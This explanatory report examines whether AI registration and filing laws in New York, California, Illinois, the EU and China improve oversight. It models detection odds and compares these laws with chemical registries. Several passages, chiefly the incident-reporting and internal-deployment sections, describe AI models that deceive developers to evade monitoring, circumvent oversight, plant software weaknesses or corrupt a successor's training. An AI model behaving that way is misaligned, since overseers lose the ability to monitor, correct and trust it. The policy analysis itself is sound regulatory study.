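# Do registration and filing requirements for AI models improve oversight?

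## How filing is supposed to improve oversight

Registration and filing requirements for AI are legal duties to enter a company, model or product on an official list, or to give an authority certain information about it. The list and the information on each entry make up a registry (or register). Several governments already keep one. China began publishing approved registrations of online algorithms in 2022 and later added chatbots and other generative services to the same system (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). In Britain, central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, and Canada launched a register of federal AI uses in November 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of the systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive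 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state. These are companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that build the most capable general-purpose models. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act.

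For safety purposes, oversight is a regulator's ability to know which models exist, judge their risks and make developers change course. A filing requirement helps regulators know which models exist. How much it helps anyone judge the risks depends on what firms write and who reads it. Filing does not by itself help regulators make developers change course.

### Four duties under one name

People use "registration" for at least four different duties, and evidence about one of them tells us little about the others.

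The lightest filing requirement is for developers to identify themselves. The items listed in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) are names, addresses, major owners and people to contact, none of which concerns what a model can do. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed AI rules in three jurisdictions, similarly saw the EU's high-risk database as mainly a contact directory, with far heavier duties elsewhere in the AI Act.

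A duty to file safety information goes further by requiring the developer to give the authority test results, descriptions of hazards or reports of accidents, which officials may or may not read. New York also has such a duty, through a separate channel. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents to the same office. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, treats frontier safety reports as confidential documents that states would need a secure channel to exchange. Information filed with the government therefore does not necessarily become public.

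Publication can happen without filing. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer posts the framework on its own website, where anyone can read it, and doesn't have to send it to an official.

An approval requirement is the heaviest of the four, because the developer may not release the product until the authority has accepted it. Pi and colleagues place China's system in this class. Filing is easy to confuse with approval because it can also be a condition of doing business. In New York, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the office does not have to reach any judgment about the model first. A missing form can make a release illegal in both places, but in China an unsatisfactory form can also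 make it illegal.

Medicines regulation can easily mislead as an analogy because it combines all four duties. Convergence Analysis offered drug registries as a precedent for model registries, and said they typically involve basic facts such as ingredients and dosage, mandatory clinical testing before release, and surveillance afterwards. Much of the protection presumably comes from the testing and the power to refuse approval, so a list of drugs without either would be much weaker.

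### From a form to a safer model

The most modest benefit of a registry is that the regulator knows whom to hold responsible. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, start from ordinary company registration. A corporation must name an agent to accept legal papers, and a lawsuit or public enforcement action begins by serving papers on that agent. This adds little for the best-known AI companies, such as OpenAI, which officials can already find, but more for a newcomer or a firm that trades under several names.

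A regulator may also spot a problem in the filing and act on it. Suppose a developer files test results showing that its model gave novices real help with a dangerous pathogen, and lists no safeguard against that use. An official who reads the filing can ask questions, demand a fix or go to court, if the law gives the office those powers. This process can fail at any step. The developer may never have run the test, or may have described the result too vaguely to alarm anyone. The official may not read the filing, or may lack the training to understand it.

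Filing might change a firm's conduct before any official reads the filing. An employee who has to describe the firm's safety tests must first find out whether the firm ran any, and a written claim can later serve as evidence against whoever made it. Pi and colleagues argue that preparing, reviewing and maintaining records reshapes how an institution works, whatever the records contain. New York's legislature seems to have counted on something similar, since the statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* links collective safety partly to developers "taking due care". But a firm can also give the whole job to lawyers who learn which sentences are safe to file while the engineers carry on as before.

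Finally, outsiders can check a developer's claims if the claims are public and the outsiders have access to the model. Researchers and journalists already do this, though unevenly. On the day the portal opened, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also announced a state centre for independent testing of frontier systems, as Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. A 30-million-dollar donation from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others supports the centre. Such testers could compare published claims with a model's actual behaviour, but they could check claims in a confidential filing only if the regulator shared it.

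### The odds that a filing catches a dangerous model

Detection by the regulator carries most of the weight in arguments for filing safety information, and simple arithmetic helps in judging it. Take all the dangerous models that developers release within a regulator's jurisdiction over some period, where "dangerous" means that a fully informed regulator would want the model changed or held back. The share that filing catches is a product of four smaller shares:

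P = c × q × r × a

Each share is a fraction of the models left after the previous step. The values below are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any country.

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value | Left out of 1,000 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (coverage) | Share of dangerous models whose developers file | 0.9 | 900 |
| q (informative filings) | Of those, share whose filings hold enough to reveal the danger | 0.5 | 450 |
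| r (filings examined) | Of those, share that a competent official examines | 0.2 | 90 |
| a (problems acted on) | Of those, share where the regulator makes the developer change course in time | 0.5 | 45 |

So P = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045. The system would catch under 5% of dangerous models, even though nine in ten developers comply and half of those file something useful.

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which here is the 0.2 for examination. Perfect coverage would raise the result only from 4.5% to 5%, whereas reading every filing would raise it to 22.5%. A legislature may therefore gain very little by closing the last gaps in coverage. Staffing appears to be a current constraint in New York, where the governor announced the oversight office's first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time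 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

Because the shares are conditional, multiplying them does not assume that the four steps are independent. It also means that a regulator's ordinary statistics can overstate or understate the shares. If 95% of developers file but reckless ones are less likely to, c is lower than 0.95, since c counts only dangerous models. If an office reads a fifth of its filings but picks the worrying ones first, r will be well above 0.2.

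Deterrence is the largest effect the product omits. If the prospect of filing leads developers to fix or abandon a share d of the models that would otherwise have been dangerous, the total share averted becomes d + (1 − d) × P. With d at 0.1 and P at 0.045, that is about 14%, and most of it comes from models that no official had to examine. It is unclear whether d is close to 0.1, because a model that never became dangerous leaves no trace in a regulator's files. A firm that expects nobody to read its filing also has less reason to be careful about it, so d probably falls when r does.

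Filing can also help officials respond to emergencies. When a model already in use starts to cause harm, they need a name, a telephone number and a list of the versions in circulation. They can get these from the filing immediately, even if nobody has read it before. A brief filing may be enough for this purpose, but the registry has to cover the model and the contact details have to be accurate. McKernon and colleagues also suggest connecting a registry to an incident database, so that officials can trace an accident to a particular model.

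The product also overstates the filing system's contribution, because some of the dangerous models counted as caught would have come to light anyway through a whistleblower or a newspaper.

### The case for a registry, and the charge of theatre

The proposal for a national model registry goes back at least to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). It was written by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time; and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They observed that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their models, and argued that it was not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have this knowledge, even if they were careful.

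Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers of models somewhat more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. Developers would keep the models themselves. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, including removal from the registry. Removal would be a serious penalty because the law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model, which would also give customers their own reason to ask for proof of registration. The scheme imposed no safety standards, but Hadfield and colleagues saw registration as the groundwork for licensing, should policymakers later want it.

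One of their arguments is that people who mean no harm will mostly register, so the duty to register helps expose those who evade it and who may deserve a closer look. This argument has some force and does not depend on anyone reading the filings closely, but it needs a second source of information. Evaders do not appear in the registry, so officials must learn from customers, cloud providers or somebody else that their models exist. This approach also misses a developer who registers on time but describes a dangerous model in reassuring terms.

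McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design a year later. A registry, on their account, would let governments monitor the technology, identify which models a rule applies to, write better-aimed rules in future and build up expertise among officials. Developers would register before deployment and confirm or update each entry twice a year. The entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open-source;
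- the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power;
- the hardware behind it and the security measures protecting it;
- its functions, and the methods and results of any tests the developer had run;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

Fines would scale with a company's turnover, and business users would have to verify that the models they use are registered.

The proposed registry was deliberately limited. It would mostly collect information that developers already had, require no particular safety test, and stay separate from licensing. The rationale was that AI evaluations were too immature in 2024 for regulators to enforce standards with confidence. The design was also meant to avoid leaks of trade secrets or hazardous knowledge, paperwork that slows developers and overwhelms administrators, and entries that are worthless because firms face no consequences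 for ignoring the duty to register.

The registry is a sensible first step, but the support for it is thinner than the list of benefits suggests. Hadfield co-wrote both proposals, the second with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, so they largely make a single case and shouldn't be counted as independent endorsements. Their main evidence is analogy. McKernon and colleagues point to registries for medical devices, chemicals, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and argue that these succeed in managing risks to society. But nuclear regulators also inspect manufacturers, and the American programme for dangerous pathogens includes inspections and background checks as well as a register, so it is hard to tell from these cases how much a registry contributes on its own. The light design also keeps q down in the formula, because a developer that has not tested for a given danger has nothing to file about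 it.

Critics go further and say that many registers are for show. Pi and colleagues summarise this literature, including Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen's work on Dutch municipal registers and Loup Cellard's on what such critics call "transparency theater". They complain that entries often give only high-level descriptions, without the detail a citizen or regulator would need to assess or challenge a decision. A register that catches no problems can also do harm by giving people false reassurance.

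McKernon and colleagues warned of "safety-washing", where the public believes a model is safe because it has passed tests too crude to find its problems. Yet they also proposed that registered models carry an official stamp or logo. Registration in their design involves no judgement of safety, so customers could easily mistake the logo for a sign that a model is safe.

The critics have mostly studied public registers of government algorithms, which are meant for citizens to read, so their objection does not automatically apply to confidential filings with a staffed regulator. Pi and colleagues add that even poor entries can be useful in bulk, because they show who is building what, where, and how fast the numbers are growing. They describe what registers can do, but expressly did not measure whether registers work. Where entries are short and nobody verifies them, the critics have the stronger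 argument about detection. With q and r both close to zero, better coverage would barely raise the product, and the register would be useful only as a contact list and a census, plus whatever deterrence it provides.

### Older regimes that offer evidence

Most AI registries are too new to have a track record. Better evidence comes from fields where firms have filed for decades, and from China, where thousands of AI companies have filed.

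REACH is the EU's main chemicals regulation, in force since 2007. Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit a dossier of data on the substance's identity, uses and hazards. Companies must produce the data themselves, which makes REACH a good test of what firms file when the law specifies the contents.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), passed in 1976, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a new chemical. The company generally has to submit only the safety data it already has, and the law requires no standard set of tests in advance. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the agency has had to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture starts.

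ClinicalTrials.gov is a public American database of medical studies, which the National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient, and a 2007 law required many trials to register and report their results. The database is of interest here mainly for preregistration, in which researchers record a study's design and main outcome before they know the results, so that readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

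China's AI filing system is the closest thing to a model registry. Companies that offer AI services to the public must give the Cyberspace Administration of China a security self-assessment and information about the company, the algorithm and the product. "Filing" is the usual translation of the Chinese term *beian*, although the process involves review. The register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities by November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues.

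### How AI models differ from chemicals and drugs

A filing that was accurate when an AI model was released can go out of date, because developers revise models often and customers adapt them further. McKernon and colleagues give the example of two people with customised versions of GPT-4, one writing an essay and the other trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon. A registered chemical keeps the same structure, although its uses may spread and new studies may appear, so deciding which changes require a new filing matters more for AI models than for chemicals.

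However, only a handful of laboratories could build frontier models when McKernon and colleagues wrote, and a rule limited to companies with revenue above 500 million dollars still covers only a few. A chemicals agency has to choose which of many thousands of dossiers to examine closely, but an office that receives a few dozen filings a year could in principle read them all, bringing r close to 1, if it could hire people able to understand them. With so few firms, simply learning their names is also less useful than in an industry with thousands of small producers.

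The comparison between AI and chemicals or drugs is weakest on testing. Toxicologists have standard protocols for many hazards, and a regulator can tell whether a company followed them. Drug trials also have agreed methods, even where people dispute the results. AI developers have many evaluations but much less agreement on which ones would show that a model is safe, and a model that passes one set of prompts may fail on another. McKernon and colleagues expected the methods to improve within a few years, and wanted registries to require standard evaluations once good ones existed. Until then, a developer can answer every question on the form truthfully without the regulator learning whether the model is dangerous, because the developer does not know.

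## What AI developers must file, and which are covered

The AI laws now taking effect largely let developers choose how to test their models. The laws differ more in what developers must file, who receives the filings, and which developers are covered.

### New York's registration form

The disclosure statement that New York requires from 1 January 2027 covers only a large developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must list every name under which it does business, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, and three points of contact for inquiries from the office and other government bodies. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, so it will often have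 no owners to list.

The form does not even have a field for a model's name, so after an accident an official could find a contact at the company but not which models it has in use. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the reported details change materially. A company whose owners and offices stay the same could release several generations of models without amending its statement.

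The Department of Financial Services charges large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the act, although section 1428 doesn't specify whether shares are based on revenue or something else. After notice and a hearing, a developer that fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, under 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

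The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. Two days after registration opened, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the state had not said which companies had registered, and that the portal required a login.

The office could probably add a list of models to the form by regulation, without a new act. Section 1428 requires whatever information the office prescribes, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the office to consider further reporting duties, including a duty to send it safety frameworks.

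### Where New York's safety information goes

Large developers disclose safety information separately, in a framework that they publish and must follow. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risks, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run them). The law lets each developer decide how to address these subjects, so two companies can set very different thresholds for danger and both comply. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework.

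The framework has to address "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to over a billion dollars of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that harms many people one at a time, for example by giving bad medical advice, falls outside the definition.

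Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to cover only seven basic matters, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, so a dangerous model and a safe one could have almost identical reports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. These summaries could reveal a danger, but developers don't have to publish the full assessments and may redact trade secrets and security details.

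Developers must also send the state two other documents. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning facts that give it reasonable grounds to think so. The report contains the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's freedom of information law.

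Theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control of a model. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt does not have to report it under that heading. Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports in the other categories will mostly help officials respond to accidents rather than prevent them.

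### California and Illinois

New York adapted its final text from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the same core duties to publish a framework, explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and report incidents. Large developers send their internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Developers must also report incidents to that office within 15 days, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and in those cases let the developer report to any appropriate authority, such as the police.

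California has no counterpart to New York's disclosure statement, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. A state can evidently require nearly all the same safety documents, including frameworks and incident reports, without keeping a register of developers. New York's form adds ownership details, a public list and a way to charge companies for the office's costs.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the bill's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Developers must send internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Most provisions start on 1 January 2027, but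 the duties on frameworks and audits start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The main novelty is that large developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, which an official who reads only the company's own summary cannot do. But the auditors assess compliance, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. New York may follow Illinois. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported on a proposal for independent audits and more authority for regulators to examine how companies develop their models.

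### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the American figure and requires developers to give notice of each model that reaches it. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission can also decide on its own initiative that a model trained with less computing power poses systemic risk, and it must publish a list of all the models classified this way.

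Developers can show that they meet the act's safety duties by signing a separate, voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. The report includes evaluation results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

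Of these filings, the EU model report gives a regulator the best chance of recognising a dangerous model, because the regulator receives the evidence and the developer's argument together, by the time the model is released. Signing the code is voluntary, however, and Meta refused when it came out. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but they can do so another way.

The EU's database of high-risk systems covers applications of AI in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A frontier model would appear only through a product that uses it. Providers (the companies that put these systems on the market) enter their own details and a description of the system's purpose. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section.

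Some systems in these areas are exempt from the high-risk rules because the provider judges that they do only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents. The original act required providers to register those systems too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this duty in its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Providers would still have had to write down their reasoning, but the authorities would have seen it only if they asked. National governments and the European Parliament kept the duty to register in the agreement they reached in May 2026. Registration helps oversight because an official can hardly ask for the reasoning behind an exemption without knowing that the system exists. The same agreement postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so we don't yet know how providers will use the exemption.

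### No federal filing duty

President Biden's 2023 order required more safety information than New York's registration form does, and earlier in a model's life. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training they were carrying out or planning, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. After President Trump revoked the order, nothing compulsory replaced it. According to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a bill, and the 2026 federal review framework is voluntary.

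Under New York's act, the state's office may accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own. Davis Polk found no such federal standard when it reviewed the act.

The table sets out the compulsory regimes, with the EU's Code of Practice included because it is the usual route to compliance there.

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
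|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure statement | Frontier model (over 10^26 operations) and revenue over $500m | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Office in the Department of Financial Services | List of filers, without contacts | $1,000 a day |
| New York, safety documents | Same; smaller frontier developers owe only basic transparency reports and incident reports | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Public website for the first two; the office for the others | Summaries and incident reports confidential | $1m, then $3m for each later violation (large developers only) |
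| California, SB 53 | Same thresholds | Much the same as New York's safety documents | Public website; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency reports public | $1m per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Public website; emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | Framework and transparency reports public; some publication of audit results | $1m, then $3m |
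| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification; model report and incidents under the code | European Commission's AI Office | List of models; model reports mostly confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Use in a listed area | Provider, purpose and status of the system | EU database | Mostly public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

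AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of letting companies write their own frameworks, but it depends on the laws covering the companies that have something to disclose.

### Powerful models below the compute threshold

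These laws all use proxies for danger to decide who must file, because nobody can measure danger itself beforehand. Each proxy misses some dangerous models, which lowers c, the share of dangerous models whose developers file.

Computing power is the most common stand-in. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs

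6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, because the total is almost ten times the EU threshold, but would have no obligations under the three state laws.

Efficient developers can stay below both thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Training methods have improved since then, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold will be more capable each year, unless developers use all the compute they save to train larger models.

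A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. New York's definition counts the original training run and any later training that the developer applies to the model, but doesn't mention the computing power used for the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce, but the final text has no such clause. The EU act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) count the generation of synthetic training data towards the total, which narrows the gap. Charnock and colleagues raise the further difficulty that letting a model compute for longer as it answers can increase its capabilities far beyond what its training would suggest.

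Still, a compute threshold has practical advantages over a capability test. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they have a model to test, and officials could check the figure against data centre records. New York covers anyone who has begun training and intends to exceed the threshold, so the duty to register can start before the model exists. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold is a sensible supplement, provided that someone tells the Commission about them.

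### Well-funded developers with little revenue

Revenue is a weaker stand-in than computing power. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model well above 10^26 operations and have almost no revenue. In New York, it would owe a basic transparency report and incident reports but no disclosure statement, framework or internal-use summary. It would also risk little by ignoring the duties it did have, because the penalties in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* apply only to large frontier developers. Such a start-up is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product.

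The laws also base the test on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first passes 500 million dollars in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. The test includes the revenue of affiliates, so a big company cannot avoid it by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary.

New York deliberately created this gap when it amended its bill. The earlier version defined large developers by their spending on computing power, which would have covered a well-funded start-up. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster. Governor Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments aligned it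 with California's law.

Revenue is easier to justify as a measure of who can afford the paperwork, and companies with many customers can also do more damage with a flawed product. Neither reason applies well to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm. California's legislature accepts in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's Department of Technology is due to advise on the law's scope from 2027, according to a legislative analysis from the California Legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, also lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape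 how the state manages AI risk.

### Developers decide whether the rules apply

A developer is normally the first to judge whether it is covered. It knows how much computing power it used, while outsiders usually have to guess. A New York official who suspects that a company belongs on the list can check its revenue against public accounts, but has no similar source for its training runs. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could provide that information, but the act does not require them to report it.

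New York requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. A company could set a high threshold and file few new reports while fully complying with its framework. The legislature probably had little choice, since companies change their models constantly and no official definition of a substantial change would fit every model.

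### Open-weight and foreign models

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has deployed it under New York law, because "deploy" includes making a model available to others for copying or modification. The original developer must therefore provide the usual documents, but someone who downloads the model generally doesn't have to. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who never has to file may well produce the most dangerous version of an open-weight model.

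European rules have a similar gap. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists and small firms whose changes are harmless, and the AI Office would have to search through them for the few modifications that matter. The original developer's filing is more useful if it covers how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, but none of the three state laws specifies such a test.

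The act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate, so on paper it covers foreign developers wherever they train their models. Collecting a penalty is harder if the company has no staff or assets in the United States. Developers must list the address of each New York office on the form, but they aren't required to have one. The EU makes most foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative inside the Union, which gives officials somebody to contact and, if necessary, pursue. Neither approach does much about a foreign company whose model weights are already on thousands of computers.

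New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. The exemption probably has little effect at present, since few universities could afford to train a model above the threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, and may never release it. Charnock and colleagues describe increasing reliance on such models to write code and do AI research. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. If such a model were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or an intruder had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's software or corrupt its successor's training data. Outside researchers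 can examine a released model, but they have no access to an internal one unless the company grants it.

Some state laws cover internal use of AI models. In New York, a large developer has to register before it develops or operates a frontier model, even if nobody outside the company will use it. The developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. New York and California also require quarterly summaries, and Illinois requires summaries at regular intervals.

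The main gap is in transparency reports, which developers don't have to publish until they deploy a model. New York's definition of "deploy" covers only access by third parties, so a company can use a model internally for a year without publishing anything specific about it. Most European duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, so they have the same gap for models kept entirely in-house. If the company later releases the model, the code requires the report to describe how the company has used it, including in developing or evaluating other models.

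The quarterly summaries could fill this gap, but the statutes barely describe them. New York requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, without specifying which models the assessment must cover, what tests it must include or how long the summary should be. A company that examines its models thoroughly will have more to report, and perhaps more to explain, than one that examines them briefly.

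Charnock and colleagues found the same vagueness in SB 53 and the EU code: both address internal use, but neither specifies what information about it a developer should disclose. They drew up a list of questions from earlier research and from what companies already publish, and grouped them under the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the company's internal rules. They would give priority to four:

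- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The last question is the most useful for a regulator because developers must answer it with a number, which officials can compare from quarter to quarter. A sharp fall would show that people were handing over control of the next model's training. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they use the models. Charnock and colleagues expect a short public version alongside a fuller confidential one, since details of a monitoring system could help an intruder, or the model itself, evade it.

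The proposal is based on a reading of the literature, and no regulator has tried its questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written claims can later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, because a written claim can be used against a company only if somebody can later compare it with what happened inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also warn that companies may examine their own practices less closely to avoid having to disclose bad news. New York's "any assessment" wording could encourage this, although a company that promised regular assessments in its framework would be breaking the law if it stopped.

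Direct access avoids some of these difficulties. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The state laws do not guarantee regulators similar access, so a developer could file New York's quarterly summaries on time for years without giving any official access to the models they describe.

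## How good the safety data in chemical filings are

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has specified for almost two decades which tests companies must file. Officials have checked what companies supplied in several thousand of these filings. Their findings give a rough idea of q, the share of filings informative enough to reveal a danger, in a field with agreed test methods.

### From one tonne to a registration number

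The one-tonne threshold for registration applies to most substances, but not to polymers, which include most plastics. Above it, the required data increase with the quantity:

- from 1 tonne, physical properties and some inexpensive tests, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria;
- from 10 tonnes, a 28-day animal study of repeated exposure and a report on how to use the substance safely;
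- from 100 tonnes, a 90-day study and a study of harm to the developing foetus;
- from 1,000 tonnes, a foetal study in a second species and a longer study of effects on reproduction.

Companies registering the same substance share their data, and one of them files the main set for the others. This saves money and reduces animal testing, but a mistake in the shared data affects every company that relies on it. If one of the larger animal studies is missing, the companies must propose it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and wait for approval before testing, so a dossier can lawfully contain a plan for a study instead of its results.

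ECHA next checks whether the file is complete, normally within three weeks. Software looks for empty fields, and since 2016 staff have also read some entries, for instance to see whether a company that omitted a test gave any reason. The regulation expressly excludes data quality and adequacy from this check. If the file is complete and the company has paid its fee, ECHA issues a registration number and the company can start selling.

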